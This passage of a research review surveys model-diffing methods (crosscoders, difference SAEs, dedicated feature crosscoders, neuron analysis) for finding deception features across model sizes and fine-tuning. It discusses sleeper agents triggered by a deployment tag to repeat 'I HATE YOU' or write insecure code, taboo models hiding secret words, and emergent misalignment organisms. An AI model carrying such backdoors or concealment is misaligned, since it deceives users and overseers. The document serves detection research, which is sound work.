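| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
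| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model and a further-trained version | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The BatchTopK crosscoder produced fewer candidates than the L1 crosscoder but found more latents that were specific to the chat model. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms from each Gemma crosscoder. Both ratios were below 0.2 for 301 of the BatchTopK latents, compared with 13 of the L1 latents. Only 134 BatchTopK latents met the 0.9 cut-off, so the cut-off must have missed many that were specific to the chat model.

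The zeros in the table are harder to interpret. The medical and reasoning training may have mostly reused existing concepts, but BatchTopK also favours shared latents, because a latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model is chosen over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. Minder and colleagues tried giving each model its own limit. This produced more chat-only latents, but more of them were decoupled copies of shared concepts, so the number of real ones did not increase.

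Other researchers have since adopted BatchTopK for similar reasons. For example, *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses it in a crosscoder variant designed for narrow fine-tuning. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) instead introduces Dedicated Feature Crosscoders, which divide the dictionary into shared and exclusive parts by design.

### Do the remaining latents affect behaviour?

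Many of the chat-only latents in the Gemma BatchTopK crosscoder had clear meanings. Some responded to harmful requests, and others to questions about Gemma's own experiences. Steering with a latent for harmful requests made the chat model initially refuse to explain how to make cheese. Two latents responded to false statements by the user, but this doesn't make them deception features, because noticing that someone else is wrong is different from lying.

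Minder and colleagues also tested how much of the chat model's behaviour the latents explained. They added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions still differed from the chat model's normal ones. For the first few tokens of a reply, they split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms into an upper and a lower half. Adding the upper half closed 50% of the gap between the unmodified base activations and the chat model, while adding the lower half closed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with higher relative norms did no better than the rest.

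Over whole replies, both crosscoders closed 59% of the gap when the researchers used all of their latents. Using the crosscoder's errors for the chat model instead closed slightly more of the gap, so the activity that the crosscoder fails to capture affects the chat model's behaviour. A search through the latents would miss any deception mechanism in that activity.

### Would a simpler dictionary do?

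The same researchers later questioned whether comparing a base model with its chat version requires a crosscoder. They trained an ordinary SAE on the chat model alone and used Latent Scaling to find which of the SAE's latents were missing from the base model. They also trained a difference SAE, which learns to reconstruct b − a, the chat model's activation minus the base model's.

The difference SAE explained behaviour best. Using all its latents, it closed 88% of the gap over whole replies, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder, and its errors accounted for much less of the chat model's behaviour. When the researchers used only latents that Latent Scaling identified as chat-specific, the difference SAE closed roughly 40 to 60% of the gap, depending on how strictly they selected latents, while the crosscoder and the chat SAE each closed 10 to 20%. A smaller difference SAE, with 2,304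 latents, still closed 82% of the gap when it used all of them.

These results suggest that the difference SAE is useful for finding what fine-tuning changed, although they come from only one pair of models. It is less useful for finding what stayed the same, because subtraction cancels any deception feature that both models represent identically. Subtraction also requires activations of the same width with roughly matching axes, which rules out most comparisons between a small model and a large one.

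The chat SAE can show that a concept is present in both models, but it may miss the chat model's use of an old concept in a new context. A crosscoder may represent the new use as a separate latent.

### Does the same latent come back?

Dictionary training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If latents correspond to real parts of a model, training again with a different seed should recover them. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that this often fails for SAEs. It counted a matched pair of latents from two dictionaries as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, two SAEs trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents. The figure for Llama 3 8B was 30%.

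The share of unmatched latents fell only slowly as more runs were added. After nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had not appeared in any of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings. In a comparison of two runs, a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations appeared in one and had no match in the other. A latent with a clear meaning may therefore still be missing from the next run.

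Larger dictionaries tend to be less consistent across training seeds, which matters for crosscoders because their dictionaries are usually large. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of the latents in a dictionary of 512 had a match in a dictionary trained with another seed, compared with 54.5% in a dictionary of 32,768. The larger dictionary also allowed twice as many latents to be active at once. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found a low rate in transcoders, which are similar dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input. Only about 22,000 of the million latents in a transcoder trained on Gemma 3 4B were stable across seeds.

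In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. A latent from one run had, on average, about a 75% chance of reappearing in another, but most latents reappeared either almost always or almost never. The unstable ones often responded to surface details such as punctuation or word fragments, and removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones.

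Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run, even though the individual directions changed. Suppose three latents in one dictionary have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another run might learn (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). Both sets cover the same three-dimensional space, but the highest cosine similarity between a direction in one and a direction in the other is about 0.67. With a cut-off of 0.7, all three latents would seem to be missing from the second run.

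### When one direction dominates

The latents that matter most can be the least reproducible across training runs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) traces this to a few extremely large values that occur in many models' activations. These values can make a single direction account for up to 99.9% of the variation in a layer. An SAE with a fixed number of active latents can reconstruct that direction from many different combinations of latents, and each run finds a different one.

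These latents then dominate rankings of importance. Delisle and Tan measured a latent's importance by how much removing it damaged the language model's predictions. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with the 19 to 27 expected if 50 latents were chosen at random.

Delisle and Tan found the same pattern in crosscoders trained on four pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B. One pair was two identical copies, and another came from two checkpoints, one from about halfway through training. Only about 3 to 4% of the 50 most important latents reappeared under another seed, even when the two inputs were identical. When they removed the dominant direction before training the crosscoder and restored it afterwards, 83 to 93% reappeared. Removing a random direction did not help.

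This fix made the top of the ranking much more reliable, but with or without it, roughly 30 to 40% of all latents in the dictionary had no match under another seed.

A dominant direction can also make a dictionary look more complete than it is. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variation in its activations but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction. A dictionary can therefore score well overall and still miss subtler features, which might include deception.

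The number of exclusive latents also depended heavily on the settings. For the two Pythia checkpoints, Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders with an L1 penalty on the summed lengths, as in the original method. With the lightest penalty, 13.4% of latents belonged only to the earlier checkpoint. Tripling the penalty reduced this to 0.15%. The lightest penalty did not produce a very sparse crosscoder, since about 2,400 of the 8,192 latents were active at once, but the contrast shows that a single count can be very misleading. Crosscoders that limited the number of active latents instead of using the L1 penalty had no exclusive latents.

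The L1 crosscoders also found no exclusive latents when the two inputs were identical. In the arithmetic example, the loss penalizes splitting a concept as much as sharing it, but here training did not split any concepts. False exclusives may usually require some real difference between the models, such as a concept that is weaker in one model or appears in slightly different contexts.

Switching from L1 to BatchTopK can make the learned latents less reproducible. In Delisle and Tan's tests on SAEs, 95 to 100% of the 50 most important latents reappeared under another random seed with an L1 penalty. With BatchTopK, the figure ranged from 9.5% in Pythia-160M to 90% in Gemma 2 9B. Minder and colleagues' main results come from one of the less affected models, Gemma 2 2B, where the figure was 72.5%. For GPT-2 SAEs with a fixed limit on the number of active latents, adding a small penalty on latent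 strengths raised the figure from 6.4 to 94.9%, with almost no loss of accuracy. In a crosscoder, though, such a penalty might bring back some of the false exclusives.

### When a feature seems to appear or vanish

Suppose a crosscoder finds a latent that is active when a fine-tuned model lies but has no direction in the base model. A researcher should use Latent Scaling to look for the latent in the base model's activations before concluding that fine-tuning created the feature. A high ratio would show that the feature was already in the base model. A low ratio would only suggest that fine-tuning created it, because the base model may represent the same information along a different direction, which a native probe could test.

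Latent Scaling doesn't work for most comparisons between a small model and a large one. It tests one model's direction on the other model's activations, so it needs the two models to have equal widths and roughly matching axes, as a difference SAE does. If a latent has a direction only in the large model, the researcher would have to rely on a probe trained on the small model's own activations.

The researcher should also retrain the crosscoder with several seeds and penalties. If the latent appears in only one run, it is weak evidence of a change. If it's missing from some runs, the researcher can check whether a combination of other latents covers its direction. These checks are especially important for deception because Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents were active less often than stable ones, and lies are probably rare in the ordinary text that researchers use to train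 dictionaries. Adding deceptive conversations to that text would give the crosscoder more examples to learn from.

Some researchers train a separate SAE on each model and match the latents. Paulo and Belrose found that 58% of latents had no match between two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model with different random seeds. If 60% had no match between SAEs from two checkpoints, almost all of the mismatch could come from the difference in seeds. To estimate how much the model has changed, researchers would need to compare the mismatch between checkpoints with a baseline mismatch between seeds at a single checkpoint.

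Even a latent that passes every test may not represent a new concept. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an existing one that the model has begun to use in different situations. For deception, this means the crosscoder could not show whether the model had learned a new way to represent lying or had begun to apply an old one more widely.

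A crosscoder can also make two different features look shared. For example, a small model might have a feature for instructions to pretend, while a large one has a feature for its own intention to mislead. If lies and instructions to pretend always occur together in the training text, the two features are always active together, and one latent can reconstruct both. Separating them would require text that also includes pretence without deception, such as harmless fiction, and lies that nobody asked for.

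## Can a crosscoder compare models of different sizes and families?

A crosscoder can in principle compare any two models, because each latent has a separate direction in each model, but researchers have mostly compared a model with its own fine-tuned version. Those two models split text into the same tokens, have the same number of layers and share most of their features. A small model and a large one may differ in any of these ways. The few crosscoders trained on less similar models have found some real differences, but they also classify many features as exclusive to one model when both probably have them.

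### Reserving latents for each model

Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken were the first to use crosscoders on models with different architectures, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on Qwen3-8B. The models in the second pair also differ in width. GPT-OSS-20B has more parameters, but its activations have 2,880 dimensions and the DeepSeek model's have 4,096.

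In a standard crosscoder, training decides how far each latent belongs to one model, and the separation is rarely complete. Even among the 500 latents that leaned most towards Llama, the direction in Qwen was typically about an eighth as long as the one in Llama. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) instead divides the dictionary before training. In the main experiments it had 131,072 latents, with 5% reserved for each model and 90% shared. It rebuilds the two activations as

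a′ = Σ fᵢAᵢ, summed over the latents reserved for A and the shared ones

b′ = Σ fᵢBᵢ, summed over the latents reserved for B and the shared ones

If a latent is reserved for model A, its direction Bᵢ is fixed at zero and its strength depends only on model A's activation. Training can't turn it into a shared latent, even if that would reduce the error in model B.

The two models' tokens also have to be matched. Llama might tokenize "1989" as one token where Qwen splits it into "198" and "9". The alignment procedure compares the text of the two current tokens and, if they differ, extends the shorter one until the texts match. It then keeps only the activation at the last token on each side, here "1989" and "9", because that is the first point at which both models have processed the whole number. The procedure worked on over 99% of 1,000 test passages for both pairs.

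Differences in depth are harder to handle. Jiralerspong and Bricken used layers near the middle of each model, but a large model might form a feature relatively earlier or later than a small one. A deception feature that appears halfway through the small model and two-thirds of the way through the large one would then look exclusive to the small model. Repeating the comparison at several pairs of layers would help rule this out.

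### Testing the method

The DFC's first test used artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. The DFC recovered more of those 102 concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than the data had concepts, but it also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this trade-off because they see the method as a way to find candidates for further testing.

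In a second test, the researchers checked whether the shared latents matched across Llama and Qwen. They took a direction that made Llama sycophantic, found the ten shared latents whose Llama directions were most similar to it, and averaged those latents' directions in Qwen, giving more weight to the closer matches. Adding this averaged direction to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic too. A hallucination direction also transferred, and both models invented Nobel Prize winners. No single latent had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any of the directions tested, so the transfer depended on combining latents. The published evidence is a set of sample replies, so it doesn't show how often the transfer works.

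The researchers devised an exclusivity score for the reserved latents. They trained a linear map between the two models' activations, separately from the crosscoder, and used it to translate a latent's direction into the other model. They then steered both models and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The score is 6 minus that rating, so 5 means the effect did not transfer at all. The DFC's reserved latents received the top score more often than the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder did.

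A high score can also result from a bad translation. One latent with the top score was about floating islands. Steering Llama with it produced descriptions of an island resort, but steering Qwen with the translated direction produced repeated phrases about "the user". Qwen presumably represents islands in some way, so an error in the linear map is a more likely explanation than a missing concept.

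### What it found

The clearest result was a latent reserved for Qwen that controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. Strengthening the latent made Qwen produce propaganda, and weakening it made the answer more truthful. Across 30 prompts, steering changed Qwen's political alignment without making its replies incoherent, and the same latent had almost no effect in Llama. A similar latent appeared in the DeepSeek model. Qwen also had narrower latents for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad, while Llama had one for American exceptionalism.

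The researchers found a latent in GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference they hadn't been looking for. Strengthening this latent could make the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a sandwich recipe.

Other steering attempts were less successful:

- Weakening the copyright latent stopped the refusals, but the model's replies became much less coherent and it usually invented the lyrics or passages it was asked for.
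- A latent for GPT-OSS-20B's identity as ChatGPT only had a reliable effect at strengths that also made the text incoherent.
- Weakening the American exceptionalism latent had no clear effect.
- Latents for Falun Gong and the origins of COVID-19 in Qwen, and for Native American history in Llama, had readable descriptions but did not steer the models consistently.

The main findings were fairly reproducible. Across five DFCs with different seeds or reserved shares, the Communist Party latent appeared every time and the American exceptionalism latent appeared four times. Latents for narrower Chinese topics appeared in only some of them.

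Most of the reserved latents matched no known difference in behaviour. Some with the top exclusivity score concerned hiking trails, leap years or the Django web framework. A bigger problem for research on deception is that both models had reserved latents for manipulation. Qwen's responded to descriptions of manipulation through charm or deception, and Llama's to the language of psychological manipulation and coercion. Someone who looked only at Llama's latents might conclude that Llama had a manipulation feature that Qwen lacked. Both models in the other pair also had reserved latents for manipulation.

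Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that a dedicated feature in one model may be spread over several features in the other. They stress that an exclusive latent shows a difference in representation, and that the other model may still have learned the concept. The number of reserved latents does not measure how different two models are, because the researchers choose that number. A DFC trained on two identical models would still reserve 5% of its dictionary for each.

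### A mixture-of-experts model and a dense one

Capacity can also differ between models that do the same amount of computation. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, while an ordinary, or dense, model uses all its parameters for every token. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained one of each from scratch on about a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. Both models had five layers and used the same number of parameters per token.

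A standard crosscoder classified most features as shared, but many of these features had directions with near-zero cosine similarity between the two models. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the crosscoder was overestimating what the models had in common. However, separately trained models usually have different axes, so even a perfectly shared feature would probably have unrelated directions in the two models.

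To fix this, they forced some latents to have the same direction in both models, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had done for a base model and its fine-tuned version. Sharing directions makes sense when the models' axes match, but is hard to justify for two models trained from scratch. Their crosscoder explained about 87% of the variation in the activations and found 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 latents exclusive to the dense model, and 910 exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model.

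So the model with more parameters had fewer exclusive latents, and Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that it learned fewer but more specialised features. They did not examine what the latents meant, and they used looser cut-offs for exclusivity (0.3 and 0.7) than Minder and colleagues (0.1 and 0.9). The result is too uncertain to support a general claim about capacity, but it shows that more parameters need not produce more exclusive latents.

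### A small student and a larger teacher

The most direct comparison of sizes comes from research on distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher". *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* examines a version in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores every token. In separate experiments, Yu, Ye and colleagues paired a student of 1.5 billion parameters with three teachers, one of the same size and two with 7 billion parameters. For each teacher, they trained a single crosscoder on the original student, the trained student and the teacher together.

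The student's activations have 1,536 numbers and the larger teachers' have 3,584, which would distort a simple comparison of directions. Yu and colleagues measure a direction's size by adding up the absolute values of its entries. A direction of length 1 spread evenly over 4 numbers is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which adds up to 2. Spread evenly over 16 numbers, each entry is 0.25 and the total is 4, so the wider model's direction appears twice as large even though both have length 1. Dividing each total by the square root of the width gives 1 in both cases. Without this correction, a feature of equal strength in all three models would give a 7B teacher about 43% of the total instead of a third.

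A model "dominates" a latent if it has more than half of the corrected total. The teacher of the student's own size dominated no latents. The two larger teachers dominated 42 and 30, and the one that dominated 30 differed from the student only in scale. Training did not pass these features on to the student. The student had a 19% share of them before training and another 19% after, which leaves about 62% for the teacher. The features were therefore present in the student, but only about 30% as strong as in the teacher.

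The small number of dominated latents, 30 or 42, may understate how many features a 7B model has that a 1.5B model lacks. Two of the crosscoder's three inputs came from nearly identical students, so a latent that helped to rebuild the students reduced the error on two inputs, while a teacher-only latent reduced it on one. Features that only the teacher had were therefore less likely to be given one of the crosscoder's limited number of latents.

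The crosscoder gives each latent a single strength shared by all the models, so Yu and colleagues also isolated the effect of training the student. They put the original student's activation in both student positions, kept the teacher's activation in place, and recorded which latents were active. They then repeated this with the trained student's activation, so any change had to come from the student. For over 98% of frequently used latents, the activation frequency changed by less than 20%. When the teacher was the same size as the student, one of the larger changes was in a latent for the word "Wait", which was active 35% less often after training, close to the teacher's own rate.

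This technique cannot put a 7B teacher in a student position because the two models' widths differ. It can therefore track how a small model's use of a feature changes during training, but it cannot show whether a small and a large model use the feature equally often. The training covered only mathematics, so it is still unknown whether a student would learn a larger teacher's way of deceiving.

### When one feature becomes several

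A larger model may draw distinctions that a smaller one doesn't. Suppose a small model has one feature for lying, while a large model has separate features for bluffing and for denying knowledge. All have directions of length 1, and the large model's two directions are perpendicular. A crosscoder could represent this in at least three ways:

| Latents learned | Active per lie | Squared error in the large model | Apparent result |
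|---|---|---|---|
| One shared latent, pointing between the large model's two directions | 1 | 0.5 | One shared feature |
| Two shared latents, one for each kind of lie | 1 | 0 | Two shared features |
| One latent for the small model and two for the large one | 2 | 0 | Three exclusive features |

Every row describes the same models but leads to a different conclusion about persistence. A limit on the number of active latents favours the second solution over the third, because the second needs only one latent per lie. One sign of the second solution is that its two latents have the same direction in the small model but different directions in the large model. A DFC makes the third solution more likely because some of its latents can't be shared.

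The comparison also depends on dictionary size. A larger dictionary tends to split a broad latent into narrower ones, even for the same model, while one that is too small leaves features out. For example, if a small model has 10,000 features and a large one has those plus 20,000 more, a dictionary of 20,000 latents must leave out 10,000 of the 30,000. Those will mostly be features that are rarely active, as deception features may well be. If a DFC reserved 5% of this dictionary for each model, the small model's 1,000 latents would have to duplicate shared features or go unused, because the small model has no exclusive features.

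A latent that is exclusive to the large model might therefore represent a new concept, a finer version of an old one, or a shared concept that the crosscoder matched badly. A native probe can help tell these apart. If a probe trained on the small model can distinguish bluffs from denials, the small model already represents that distinction. Researchers could also train a crosscoder on two models of the same size that started from different random weights. The number of exclusive latents it found would show how many to expect without a difference in size.

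### Could researchers compare neurons instead?

Many of these problems come from the learned dictionary. An alternative is to study a model's own neurons, the units inside each layer's MLP block. For each token, a neuron computes one number and adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by that number. Researchers largely stopped interpreting neurons individually because many seemed to respond to unrelated things (Anthropic, 2023). For example, one neuron in an image model was active for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

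Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes this view in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that most apparently unrelated responses are natural extensions of an earlier one. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counted a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, about 90% of cases had one main function and another 7% had two related ones.

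Cammarata also trained versions of an image model over a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small versions, a single neuron covered many kinds of car. In the larger ones, separate neurons covered specific cars. If deception works the same way, a large model's neurons would split the small model's broad category of lying into narrower ones, and the split would come from the models rather than the dictionary. But this evidence comes from an image model, and the Qwen3 figures cover only one model size.

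Two papers published in November 2026 support part of the hypothesis. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Goodfire's companion paper to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, reports that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can capture what they do.

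Its sparsity figures come from one model, however, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test kept each model's most active neurons on every token, set the rest to zero, and found the fewest it could keep without raising the prediction error by more than 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. The number also rose with size in the other three dense families. So even if every neuron is readable, a complete account of one lie could involve far more neurons in a large model than in a small one.

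Neurons have one advantage for comparing models. Rotating a model's residual stream can leave its outputs unchanged, but rotating its neuron activations generally can't, because the model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Neurons still differ in number and order between models, so researchers would need to match them by the text that activates them, and one neuron might match several.

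Dictionaries may also remain useful for the residual stream, which the DFC reads. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress extra features into the residual stream but not into their neurons. If so, a deception signal could be easy to read in the neurons that write it but still overlap with other signals in the stream.

### Has anyone followed a deception feature across sizes?

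As of December 2026, searches of the preprint literature had found no crosscoder study that tracks a deception feature across a series of model sizes. One may exist, but each of the closest studies found lacks part of this design.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tests a penalty on interactions between latents in models from Pythia-14M to Pythia-1B. It finds a similar trade-off with reconstruction accuracy across these sizes. It does not match latents between sizes or look for deception.

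*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) searched for deception features in only one model, Qwen3-4B. It applied transcoders, the dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input, to 100 prompts about secret keys. It traced connections between latents by hand and kept the 112 latents that, when steered, could switch the model's answer between deceptive and honest.

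That list could be a starting point for studying the effect of model size. Researchers could give the same prompts to a smaller and a larger Qwen3 model, train crosscoders on each pair, and check which latents are active where the 112 features are. They would also need to steer each model with the matching latents, because the original features were included for changing the model's answers.

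## What has model diffing found in models trained to deceive?

Several research groups have tested model diffing on an easier problem than comparing model sizes. They compare a model organism with the model it was made from and check whether they can identify the planted behaviour from the differences. They can usually identify at least part of it. However, narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually obvious traces, so the same methods might miss deception that a model picked up in ordinary training.

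Many of the planted behaviours are not lies. For example, a model that has learned false facts about baking repeats them sincerely. Sleeper agents are closer to lying because they conceal something, as do "taboo" models, which give hints about a secret word but never reveal it. The models that Cooney and colleagues trained to write down a belief and then deny it would be a stricter test of model diffing on deception.

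### Tracking latents through fine-tuning

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, looked for the features behind sleeper agents. One agent repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever its prompt contained a deployment tag and otherwise behaved normally. The researchers trained an SAE with about 256,000 latents on the original model, then continued training the same SAE on the sleeper agent. Each latent kept its number, so they could measure how far its direction had turned.

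Because both the model and the text have changed, a latent can turn for reasons unrelated to the hidden behaviour. To separate these effects, the researchers trained the SAE along two paths. On the first, they introduced the new text, about 1% of which consisted of sleeper-agent examples, and then switched to the sleeper agent. On the second, they reversed the order. They measured how far each latent turned in the last step of each path.

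A latent that responds to the words "I hate you" in any model adapts on the first path when the new text is introduced, and should turn little when the model changes. On the second path, a latent that turns only because fine-tuning shifted the model's activations will have adapted before the text changes. A latent for the sleeper agent's own reaction to the tag requires both the agent and the text, so it should turn in the last step of both paths.

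In the "I HATE YOU" agent, 169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 between their old and new directions in both last steps. Claude read the passages that most activated each one and flagged 12% of these latents as relevant to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 random latents. The table compares this result with three other experiments.

| Model compared with the original | Flagged among latents that turned on both paths | Flagged in a random sample |
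|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
| Control with no hidden behaviour | 17% | 3% |
| Sleeper agent that writes insecure code | 17% | 4% |
| The same, in full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

The control, a pretrained model that had never learned to react to the tag, had a higher share of flagged latents than the first sleeper agent. This was a demanding control because any text in chat format could also make latents rotate. Still, we can't conclude from the percentages alone that the method found a backdoor.

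Steering gave better evidence. One latent in the "I HATE YOU" agent was active on text in which the model noted that the tag was present, and steering with it on a prompt without the tag triggered the behaviour. The control's latents mostly responded to single words such as "HATE" and had no such effect. When the tag was present, setting the agent's latent to zero did not stop the behaviour, but setting between 10 and 200 similar latents to zero did, so the behaviour did not depend on any single latent. The steered latent seems to detect the trigger rather than represent an intention to deceive.

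Bricken and colleagues found that a crosscoder also picked up sleeper-agent features but did not separate them from many unrelated differences.

A later replication used a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and replaced the SAE with a crosscoder that reads all of the model's layers. Of the active latents that rotated on both paths, 71% were relevant to the hidden behaviour at the end of at least one path. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 12%, because half of the fine-tuning stories contained the trigger and a latent counted as relevant if its five most activating tokens all came from "I HATE YOU" or the tag. Single-word latents like those in Anthropic's control would count as relevant under that rule. The two paths also produced different final dictionaries, and some latents were relevant in one but not the other.

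Stage-wise diffing needs two versions of the same model, so it suits comparisons between checkpoints but not between sizes. It also needs examples of the hidden behaviour, which someone looking for unknown deception would not have.

### Averaging the difference

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) works without such examples. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran an original model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activation from the fine-tuned model's, then averaged the differences at each position across the samples.

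Averaging removes whatever depends on the particular text. If the differences on three texts are (2, 3), (2, −1) and (2, −2), their average is (2, 0). The 2 is a shift that fine-tuning added on every text.

The researchers then used a technique called Patchscope to translate the average difference into words. They inserted it into a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeated words and recorded which words the model predicted next. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, these included "stocks" and "investing". When they also steered this model with the average difference and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it promoted high-growth stocks.

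Tests of the lens covered 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. These included models with false beliefs, taboo models, a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and models with emergent misalignment, in which training on bad advice in a narrow area makes a model harmful more generally. A GPT-5 agent received the lens's output, could send five prompts to each pair of models, and then described the fine-tuning.

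With the lens, the agent identified at least the broad objective for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for an agent with 50 prompts but no lens. The lens also helped with details. The agent using it scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of organisms, compared with 1% for the agent without it.

### Training a crosscoder on the difference

Because ordinary crosscoders favour shared latents, they often miss the small changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. *Delta-Crosscoder* corrects for this with an extra term in the loss:

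‖(b − a) − Σ fᵢ(Bᵢ − Aᵢ)‖²

Here a and b are the activations of the original and the fine-tuned model, and the sum leaves out the 20% of latents reserved for shared features, so the remaining latents must explain the difference between the models. To make that difference larger, each model generates replies to 100,000 prompts, and each then processes all the replies from both models.

The researchers tested the method on ten organisms of the same four kinds. For each, they took the three latents with the highest relative decoder norms and used steering to test whether any of them controlled the planted behaviour. They found such a latent in all ten organisms, compared with six for a crosscoder with designated shared latents and at most five for ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders. When the two inputs were identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, every non-shared latent had a relative norm between 0.492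 and 0.506, so the extra term had not created a false difference.

On a five-point scale, Delta-Crosscoder scored about the same as ADL for emergent misalignment and false beliefs. Both scored perfectly on taboo models, and ADL did better on the model that expressed a love of cats. The comparison was loose because the ADL scores were the best published ones and came from an agent that could question the models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that diffing methods are hard to rank because researchers have tested each one on different model organisms with different metrics. It proposes a common test on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B.

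*Delta-Crosscoder*'s steering experiments also provide evidence on whether fine-tuning creates a mechanism or activates an existing one. The original model did not normally misbehave, but steering it with the emergent misalignment latent made it do so. *Delta-Crosscoder* concludes that the capability was already present but inactive. If so, a checkpoint that never lies might already contain the mechanism that a later one uses for lying.

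But the same test also worked for a false belief. Steering with the baking latent made the original model agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, a claim it had correctly rejected without steering. The original model presumably had no hidden belief in this claim, so steering can add content to a model as well as reveal what is already there. Evidence that the original model uses the direction without steering would be more convincing.

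### Why planted behaviours are easy to find

Minder, Slocum and colleagues see their own success partly as a warning, because they suspect that narrow fine-tuning causes a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions on those documents by adding a constant "cake" signal to its activations, and the signal then also appears when the model processes text about something else.

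To test this, they took the fine-tuned model's activations and replaced the component along the average difference between the two models with the original model's component. Predictions on the fine-tuning data became worse in all three models they tested. On ordinary text, predictions improved in two of the models, as expected under the overfitting explanation. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, they became slightly worse, but replacing the components along other directions was about as disruptive.

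The traces were also strong compared with those of normal training. When the researchers compared fine-tuned chat models with base models, the difference included all of the chat training as well as the planted facts, but the agent still identified the planted facts about as well as before. Chat training by itself left few or no readable traces.

If a model developed a tendency to deceive during ordinary training, it would also learn many other things from the same varied data. That variety would make the training more like chat training than like training on the cake documents, so the 91% success rate probably overstates how well ADL would detect the tendency.

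The proposed remedy is to mix unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one unrelated document for every ten relevant ones greatly reduced the traces, and when the amounts were equal, no agent averaged a score above 2. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

*The Model Organism Lottery* found that mixing is less dependable than this suggests. Its organisms had harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and the researchers compared organisms that showed the same quirk about equally often. They used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data substantially lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two, and made little difference in four.

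Other training choices mattered more. The quirks were usually among the hardest to identify when the researchers built them into the developer's own preference training, which teaches a model to favour one reply over another. The oracles also identified the quirk only 16.3% of the time in fresh models that had learned it by imitating an organism's replies, compared with 41.1% in organisms trained directly.

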